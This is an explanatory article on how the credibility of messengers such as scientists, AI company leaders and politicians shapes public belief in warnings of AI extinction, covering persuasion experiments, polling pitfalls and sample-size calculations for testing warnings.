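# How authority figures shape public belief about catastrophic AI risk

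## Warnings of AI catastrophe and why the messenger matters

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all people. Scientists, company executives and politicians have issued many such warnings since 2023, and other experts have publicly rejected them. Most people cannot check which side is right, because the dispute is largely about systems that nobody has built yet, and much of the evidence is in technical research that takes years of training to read. They can still form an opinion of the speaker by asking whether he or she knows the field, and whether he or she has a reason to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

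The messenger is the person or body to whom an audience attributes a statement about AI risk. Messengers differ considerably in what they know and what they stand to gain. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the two most cited computer scientists, warns of extinction. Sam Altman signed the same warning as Bengio while running OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and issued a public warning. The US congressman Ted Lieu signed a warning in 2023.

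Other experts think the warnings are misguided. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that attention belongs on the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite that article for the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and serves the interests of technology companies. The point about companies' interests concerns the motives of the people who give the warning, and it would carry weight even with someone who had never examined the argument that AI could cause extinction.

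### The warnings since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, left Google at the start of May 2023. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to draw attention to the technology's dangers. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), Hinton denied the *New York Times*'s implication that he had left to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had acted very responsibly.

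On May 30 of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk (the "extinction statement"), which is now the best-known extinction warning. The signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed. So did the heads of three leading AI companies (Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader from Meta signed.

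The Center for AI Safety explains on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that it gathered signatures to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share that concern. Common knowledge here means that people hold a view and also know that others hold it.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a second joint statement. It went further than the first by calling for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The accompanying text lists extinction as one concern among several, along with economic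 displacement and the loss of civil liberties.

The organizers of the 2025 call also recruited well beyond science and industry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. By July 2026 the call had 71,390 signatures. The institute had published an earlier letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

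The warnings of September 2026 came largely from inside the companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Coxon resigned, two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of his claims. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research.

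### Source credibility

Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for an audience's judgment of a messenger. The literature review in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* divides it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how far the audience thinks the messenger is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness is how far it thinks the messenger will report that truth honestly.

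Listeners in the AI debate often accept a speaker's expertise but doubt the speaker's motives. Few people doubt, for example, that the head of an AI company knows the technology. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, the former technology executive Steve Dowling described such leaders' alarming talk as partly fundraising, since a product that sounds immensely powerful appeals to investors. Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, told the same outlet that some executives say the warnings reflect real concern. Learning more about an executive's technical record cannot settle the question of motive, because the record is evidence only of expertise.

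In the classic experiment on source credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether the same text would change more minds under a trusted name than under a distrusted one. Their subjects, Yale students in an advanced history course, first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, in which they also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, Hovland came in as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles.

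The articles dealt with current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. For each topic, Hovland and Weiss wrote one version arguing yes and one arguing no, and put either a trusted or a distrusted name at the end. The submarine article named as its source either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1.3% had rated trustworthy. The students answered questions about their opinions immediately after reading and again, without warning, four weeks later.

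The source's name made a large difference at first. Hovland and Weiss counted how often a student's opinion moved toward the article's position and subtracted the cases where it moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, it was 36.0% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s. Students learned about the same amount from both kinds of source, averaging 3.36 correct answers on a four-question factual quiz with a trusted source and 3.26 with a distrusted one, so the gap came from how readily they accepted the articles rather than how well they understood them.

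After four weeks the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources fell by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted sources rose by 7.4, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. The proposed explanation is that distrust stops people from accepting a message but not from remembering it. Over time they stop connecting the content with its source, so their distrust of the source has less effect on whether they accept the message. Psychologists call the delayed gain of a distrusted message the sleeper effect.

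The experiment's main analysis rests on 61 students who attended all three sessions, a small and unusual group. There was also no neutral source for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate how much a trusted source helps from how much a distrusted one hurts. Hovland and Weiss expected the sleeper effect to fail where a speaker and a position are so closely linked that people recall the speaker whenever they think of the issue. This may well be true of some AI warnings, since someone who has followed the subject will find it hard to think about extinction without also thinking of Hinton or Altman.

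In later research, the advantage of a credible source shrank over time but did not, on average, vanish as it did at Yale. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 sets of data covering about 4,500 people. Credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.35 standard deviations right after the message and by 0.21 at a second measurement, on average about two weeks later. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.)

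The true sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, is less dependable. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate, and ran 16 experiments to determine when it occurs. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) later reviewed the accumulated studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found it mainly where both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong initial impression. It was also stronger when people learned of that reason after the message. A warning from a messenger the audience distrusts therefore cannot be counted on to become more persuasive with time.

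### Judging the argument or judging the speaker

Credibility does not matter equally to everyone. A person who hears a warning can weigh the reasons in it, which is argument-based persuasion, or can accept or reject it because of who gives it, which is source-based persuasion. The extinction statement is close to a pure case of the second kind. It consists of 22 words and a long list of names, and it offers no argument that AI could cause extinction. (Many of the signatories have argued the case at length elsewhere.)

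Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested when people are swayed by the arguments and when by the source. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favor of requiring every senior to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half of the students believed the requirement might start the following year, when it could affect them, and half believed it would start in ten years. Half were told that the recording was based on a report by a national commission led by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a high school class. Some students heard strong arguments, with statistics and other data, while others heard weak ones, with anecdotes and personal opinion. The table gives each group's average attitude toward the exam on a standardized scale, where higher scores are more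 favorable. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| When the exam would start, and the arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students themselves, strong arguments persuaded them regardless of the source, and weak arguments failed even when they came from a distinguished commission. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered more than the arguments. Each group had only about 18 students, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern using the speaker's likability instead of expertise.

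Petty and colleagues argue that whether people weigh arguments depends on their motivation and ability. Weighing arguments is hard work, and people do it when being wrong would have consequences for them. They also find it easier to evaluate a claim about something they have already thought about. When either motivation or ability is missing, people can rely on a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right," which takes less effort.

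This theory is awkward to apply to extinction from AI. The warning, if true, is highly relevant to every listener, which ought to make people attend to the arguments. But many people may regard the danger as remote, and in the Missouri experiment about exams, a ten-year delay was enough to shift attention to the source. Ability is the bigger obstacle, because even someone badly frightened by the idea of uncontrollable AI cannot easily tell a good technical argument from a bad one. The theory therefore suggests that most of the public will rely heavily on the messenger, though this is an extrapolation from the exam experiment.

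The two routes also overlap. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* points out that even people who think hard about a message may read its arguments more or less charitably depending on who makes them. The arguments in a warning can also raise or lower the messenger's credibility. In the Missouri experiment, students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Labeling the author an "expert" changed the rating much less, from 5.7 to 6.8.

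Petty and colleagues chose their "strong" arguments because earlier students had reacted to them with mostly favorable thoughts, and an argument can get that reaction and still be wrong. These experiments explain why people come to believe a warning, but they don't show whether the warning is true.

### Four questions to ask of a warning

Anyone judging how an audience will receive a particular warning needs to consider first who is speaking. They need to assess the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness separately, as the audience sees them rather than as the speaker does.

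A warning is harder to attribute to self-interest when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left a post at Google before speaking freely, while a chief executive who describes a product as dangerously powerful may attract investment by doing so. However, the public may not notice this difference or give the speaker credit for it.

How many experts agree also matters, because a single scientist may be an outlier. A joint statement shows that others share the view, but its list of signatories doesn't show how many experts declined to sign or never saw it. A count like 71,390 signatures doesn't help much either, since anyone could sign.

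The effect of a source's credibility also depends on the audience. In the studies that Kumkale and colleagues pooled, the immediate advantage of a credible source reached 0.75 standard deviations among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge of the subject, compared with 0.24 among well-informed people who had already formed an attitude. Audiences also disagree about who is credible. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence, but probably few Americans would trust both of them.

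## How to measure belief in AI catastrophe and the effect of a messenger

Comparing how many people Hinton and Altman persuade requires measuring what people believe, and the result depends heavily on how the question is asked. *The Argument's 25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care (2026)* reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, which the online magazine ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled gave the first answer without the second, so only about 2% gave both. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly were therefore presumably thinking of something other than extinction.

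The first figure measures belief and the second measures salience, which is how high people rank an issue among those they care about. A warning could raise one without the other, so anyone testing a warning should decide in advance which one it is meant to change.

### How the question shapes the answer

Asking people how likely AI is to cause extinction puts the idea in their heads. To find out how many think of it unaided, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

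More people name AI when they choose from a list than when they answer in their own words. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI. Nearly everyone in the free-answer survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, which should have lowered every figure in the YouGov poll. Climate change was lower, at 38% compared with 58% in the free answers, but AI was higher despite this. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but worry about looking silly.

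Americans give similar answers when they choose from a list. In *YouGov's Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. From the same list, 11% chose the bees dying out and 3% chose a zombie apocalypse.

An unprompted question is a poor measure of how many people would accept the risk as real, because it misses people who believe in it but think of other things first. It is more useful for tracking whether the idea is spreading, as long as the wording stays the same. *Existential Risk Observatory's 34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports such a series from the Observatory, an advocacy group that has asked Americans for their top three extinction risks since December 2022. The share naming AI was 7% at first, then 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With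 300 people per survey, a rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but a rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The group recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies and whose users are not a cross-section of the country. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

Answers about likelihood also depend on the period the question covers. Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no time limit, and 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Some of that gap may come from the answer options, since people could read "somewhat likely" as weaker than "moderately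 likely". When Elsey and Moss asked for the most likely cause of extinction, only 4% chose AI.

These figures are too old to measure opinion today, but they show that a careful pollster could have truthfully reported 4%, 9%, 22% or 44% in the same spring.

Many polls ask about concern instead. The question in *YouGov's How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI (2023)* ends with "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Elsey and Moss point out that people may answer such a question according to how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible. To measure anxiety alone, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or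 not at all.

Naming a cause can raise concern too. In 2023 YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any way it might happen, and 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned. A higher share were concerned about AI specifically causing it. Extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, but a concrete story is easier to worry about than an abstract one. In March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race without saying which, 41% were concerned.

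All this helps reconcile The Argument's 27% with a much larger number. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can consistently call it both unlikely and concerning. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 46% of Americans (73 minus 27) are concerned about the threat without thinking extinction likely.

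The Quinnipiac question is also easy to agree with, because it asks about something that "could potentially" happen, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. YouGov's stronger wording drew less concern that month. *YouGov's Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, both well below 73%. But The Argument polled registered voters in early summer, while Quinnipiac polled all adults after a series of prominent warnings, so part of the gap could be a real change in opinion, and pollsters would have to repeat the same question to measure how much.

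### Agreement bias and weakly held opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. This agreement bias affects any poll that asks whether people agree with a claim, as several pollsters did with the extinction statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) cites a poll in which 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Nobody knows how many of the 59% would have agreed with the opposite claim, that extinction from AI should not be a global priority.

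Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked some questions about agreement with the statement and others about support for it. Using two formats guards against the quirks of a single one, but both present only one side. It would be better to give people two opposing statements and ask which is closer to their view, or to show half of them a reversed version of the statement. People can also agree with the extinction statement without thinking extinction is likely, because a 1% risk could be enough to make reducing it a global priority.

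A survey question can itself include a messenger. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some AI research. One version told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Support ranged from 58% to 61% across YouGov's versions. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. The wording may not explain the whole difference, since one of YouGov's versions included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. But a pollster who wants to know what people believe before they hear from an expert should not mention experts in the question.

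Many of these opinions are also weakly held. *Annenberg Public Policy Center's Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports on 1,241 Americans whom the center interviewed in February or March and again in June or July. It measured the correlation between their first and second answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for what people expected AI to do to the United States and 0.55 for their views on new data centers nearby.

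Some of those people had changed their minds for good reason. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between the interviews. But the correlation was only 0.66 even for how often people used AI, which is a fact about their own behavior, so some of the instability must come from real changes in use or from careless answering. The center did not ask about extinction. Opinions about it may well be less stable, because people have had less reason to form them. Elsey and Moss warn that questions about AI risk may pick up "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

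Random changes of this kind mostly cancel out in an average. The share of Americans who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative was 42% in the first Annenberg interview and 39% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error, even though many individuals changed their answers. So when researchers test a warning, some people will give a higher estimate of the risk the second time even if they have heard nothing in between.

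Respondents may also hide what they think. Elsey and Moss looked for this by asking respondents how many *other* Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents might underreport the belief for fear of sounding unhinged, or they might overestimate how many others hold it.

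### An experiment that isolates the messenger

Researchers can isolate a messenger's effect by keeping an article the same and changing only the name at the end, as Hovland and Weiss did in 1951. If a scientist's warning differs from an executive's in wording, length or arguments, researchers can't tell whether the speaker or the text changed readers' beliefs. They also need to assign the versions at random, because people who choose to listen to Hinton differ from those who choose to listen to Altman. Random assignment removes such differences on average, including the ones nobody thought to measure.

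The experiment also needs a control group that receives no warning. Without one, researchers can only compare the messengers with each other. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups, then ask everyone to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The results in this table are invented.

| What the group reads | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| An unrelated text of the same length | 15% |
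| The warning, with no name attached | 18% |
| The same warning, attributed to a university scientist | 20% |
| The same warning, attributed to the head of an AI company | 17% |

In this example, the text alone raises the estimate by 3 points. Naming the scientist adds 2 more, and naming the executive subtracts 1, so the treatment effect of the executive's warning is still positive, at 2 points. With only the scientist and executive groups, researchers would know that the scientist's warning led to an estimate 3 points higher than the executive's, but they couldn't tell whether the executive's warning had raised the estimate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

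Researchers testing the effect of a messenger may have to attribute a statement to someone who never made it. They can avoid this deception by attributing the 22-word extinction statement to either Hinton or Altman, since both signed it.

Hinton and Altman differ in more than their jobs. One is more famous than the other in some circles, and people may like or dislike either for reasons unrelated to AI. An experiment that compares only these two men can show that Hinton is more persuasive than Altman, but not that scientists are more persuasive than executives. To test the broader claim, researchers need several scientists and several executives, or descriptions such as "a professor of computer science" that don't identify anyone. Each added messenger also means more comparisons. A Chinese experiment covered in the next section used six sources, which make 15 pairs. If all six were equally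 persuasive, testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level would produce an average of 0.75 false differences.

### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually give the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to detect an effect of that size.

The formula comes from two conventions. First, researchers accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so it must exceed 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between two groups. Second, they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect ("80% power"), so the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With n people per group, the standard error is √(2/n)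 standard deviations. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

The table shows this calculation for several effects. Its last column expresses each effect as a change in the share of people who call extinction likely, starting from The Argument's 27%.

| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Approximate change from 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 53 | 24 points |
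| 0.35 | 130 | 16 points |
| 0.2 | 400 | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4 points |

In the studies that Kumkale and colleagues pooled, credible sources had an average immediate advantage of 0.35 over non-credible ones. A single short message about AI could easily have a smaller effect, because people have already heard other warnings and the messenger's name is only one detail in what they read. A change of 4 points in national opinion would matter to a campaigner, but detecting it takes 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 for the four-group experiment above.

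An experiment with 53 people per group can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 27% to about 51%. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment will find a significant difference only about 8% of the time. Those significant results will also overstate the effect, because with groups that small a difference has to reach about 0.38 standard deviations to count as significant, nearly four times the true effect. Striking results from small studies therefore deserve suspicion, especially when other small studies may have found nothing and gone unpublished.

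A study can miss a real difference between messages, especially if it has few participants. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk. One text reported that experts were worried, and another told a story about humans gradually losing control of AI. Readers rated how much the text had changed their concern, from −1 for less concerned to 3 for much more concerned. The story averaged 1.88 and the expert text 1.52, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time). With about 25 readers per text, a comparison of two texts could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the pilot leaves open whether stories work better than expert opinion.

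Wilson also reports that 79% of readers became more concerned, but this is weak evidence because there was no control group and readers rated their own change right after reading a text plainly meant to worry them. Twenty of the 100 readers were also Wilson's friends and family.

Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask everyone the same question before the experiment. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 for expectations about AI's impact, which would reduce a required sample of 1,600 people per group to about 950. But an early question about extinction may reveal what the study is about, so it is safer to ask it some days ahead, among questions on other subjects.

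Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make a sample resemble the population, but this weighting makes the poll's estimates less precise. Annenberg's estimates from 1,320 respondents in the summer of 2026 were about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 790.

### Differences between parties

Testing whether a messenger affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes far more people than testing whether the messenger has an effect at all. Suppose each experimental group is half Democrats and half Republicans. The estimate for each party then uses only half the sample, which makes it less precise than the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other combines the errors of both. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. Because the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, researchers need four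 times as many people to detect a party difference as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

Detecting a party difference of 0.1 takes about 6,400 people per group, compared with 1,600 for an average effect of the same size. Studies often need even more people, because the difference between parties is usually smaller than the average effect. If a warning moves Democrats by 0.125 and Republicans by 0.075, the average effect is 0.1 but the difference is only 0.05, which takes about 25,600 people per group to detect.

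Ordinary national polls are much too small to measure how a warning's effect differs between parties. Annenberg's summer survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. If the center had shown a warning to a random half of each party, it could have reliably detected a difference in the warning's effect only if that difference was at least about a third of a standard deviation, and weighting would have raised that threshold.

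A common error is to report that a warning "worked" among Democrats but not Republicans because only the effect among Democrats was statistically significant. Two nearly identical effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold, so researchers have to test whether the effects differ from each other.

### What before-and-after studies can show

Some of the best-known evidence on extinction warnings comes from studies that surveyed people before and after a message, with no control group. In March 2023, the *Existential Risk Observatory's Paper Summary* described ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch residents each, recruited through Prolific. Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then watched a video or read an article about the danger and answered again. The materials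 included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also reports that "awareness" increased in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This second result is harder to interpret because the Observatory counted people as more aware if they moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, but grouped those who moved AI down with those who made no change. Even if people had answered at random, some would have moved AI up and been counted as more aware. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, since decreases pull the average down.

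Participants gave their second answer just after seeing material that argued for a higher one, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted a higher answer and given one to please them. A control group that answered twice with an unrelated video in between would show how much of the 6.8-point average change came from repeating the question, but not how much came from wanting to please. The researchers didn't check whether the change lasted.

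The study also can't show which messenger works best. Videos raised estimates 4.8 points more than articles did, but two of the videos featured Musk and Hawking, so the difference could come from the medium, the famous speakers or what they said. With 50 people per item, a comparison of any two items could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or larger.

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compares the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked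 questions after that.

The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median jumped by 20 points because the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 attendees, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

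The wording also pushed the estimates up. Kestin and Soares asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed with little to stop them. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a high answer to that question and a low one to The Argument's.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average increase of 12 points. The average increase was 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. The pattern fits the larger source effects that Kumkale and colleagues found among people with little knowledge and no prior attitude. However, Kestin and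 Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about extinction, and the speaker and the moderator ran the survey. Before the event, 93% already agreed with the extinction statement, which left little room for the increase to 96%. The study shows that an hour of argument and discussion can shift the stated views of some interested newcomers, at least for the evening. It can't separate the effect of Soares as a messenger from that of the arguments, the questions or the mood in the room.

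Organizers of a similar event could get much better evidence with little extra effort. If more people sign up than the room can hold, they can assign seats by lottery and send everyone the same survey a week later. Those who missed out would be a control group, and the organizers could see whether any effect had lasted the week. To separate the speaker's effect from that of the talk itself, they would still need to have someone else give the same talk.

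## Choosing a messenger: scientists, company leaders, officials and journalists

In surveys about new technology, people usually say they trust scientists far more than company leaders. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, reported by Fortune (2024), 74% of respondents trusted scientists to inform them about innovations, compared with 51% for chief executives, 47% for journalists and 45% for government leaders. Respondents trusted their own peers as much as they trusted scientists, partly because both groups seem relatively independent.

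For a later survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults about AI safety specifically. It interviewed them for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents most trusted guidance from AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. According to the Future of Life Institute, 69% chose researchers or international bodies. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but the high ranking for scientists is in line with Edelman's results.

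About one in five respondents trusted none of the messengers. The share was higher among conservatives and rural residents (29% each) and among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%), so someone who distrusts every messenger may still take the danger seriously.

Bryson Gillette also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. They were also the least likely to call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, at 48% compared with 79% of the highest scorers. Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility matters most to people who know little, so executives might be relatively persuasive to the people whose minds are easiest to change, though nobody seems to have tested this.

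The preference for academics isn't only American. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries by the media-analysis firm CARMA. Academics were the most trusted voices on AI, almost half of respondents trusted journalists, and chief executives were among the least trusted. But in the 6,006 news articles CARMA analyzed from the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. CARMA's clients are largely companies that want better publicity, and it asked about AI in general rather than the dangers of AI. Still, if the figures are roughly right, most expert comment on AI in the news comes from people the public doesn't especially trust.

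### How Americans rate AI scientists

Scientists who work on AI have a worse reputation than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups using a national sample of 1,716 US adults in February 2025. The researchers had asked a similar sample about climate scientists in November 2023. Respondents rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5. The table shows six of them, and higher scores are more favorable.

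| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists scored below scientists in general on all 13 items. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences, the lowest-scoring item in both 2024 and 2025. However, the gap between the two groups was slightly larger on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52).

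The gap in competence was only 0.26. The public has few doubts about AI scientists' expertise and many more about their trustworthiness. Explaining who pays the speaker might therefore help more than opening a warning with a long list of the speaker's technical achievements.

These ratings don't show how people would react to a warning. Someone who thinks AI scientists are causing unintended consequences already partly agrees with a scientist who says so, and might welcome the admission. Respondents may also have been thinking of engineers at AI companies rather than university professors. That would explain why AI scientists have a poor reputation while "AI researchers at universities" top the list in Bryson Gillette's survey.

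Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The smaller gap mostly reflects a lower opinion of AI scientists among liberals, so it gives little reason to expect AI scientists to be better than other scientists at persuading conservatives. Relative to scientists in general, liberals marked AI scientists down by 0.57 points more than conservatives did. The average markdown across the 13 items was only about 0.33, so conservatives probably rate AI scientists about the same as other scientists, whom they already rate lower than liberals do.

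An audience also can't easily tell which AI scientists have studied the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Familiarity may not be the cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Either way, an audience that trusts AI researchers as a group will trust one who has barely looked at the question as much as one who has spent years on it.

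### Experiments that vary the messenger

In Edelman's survey, scientists were 27 percentage points ahead of journalists in trust, but a recent experiment suggests that the difference in how many minds they change can be close to zero.

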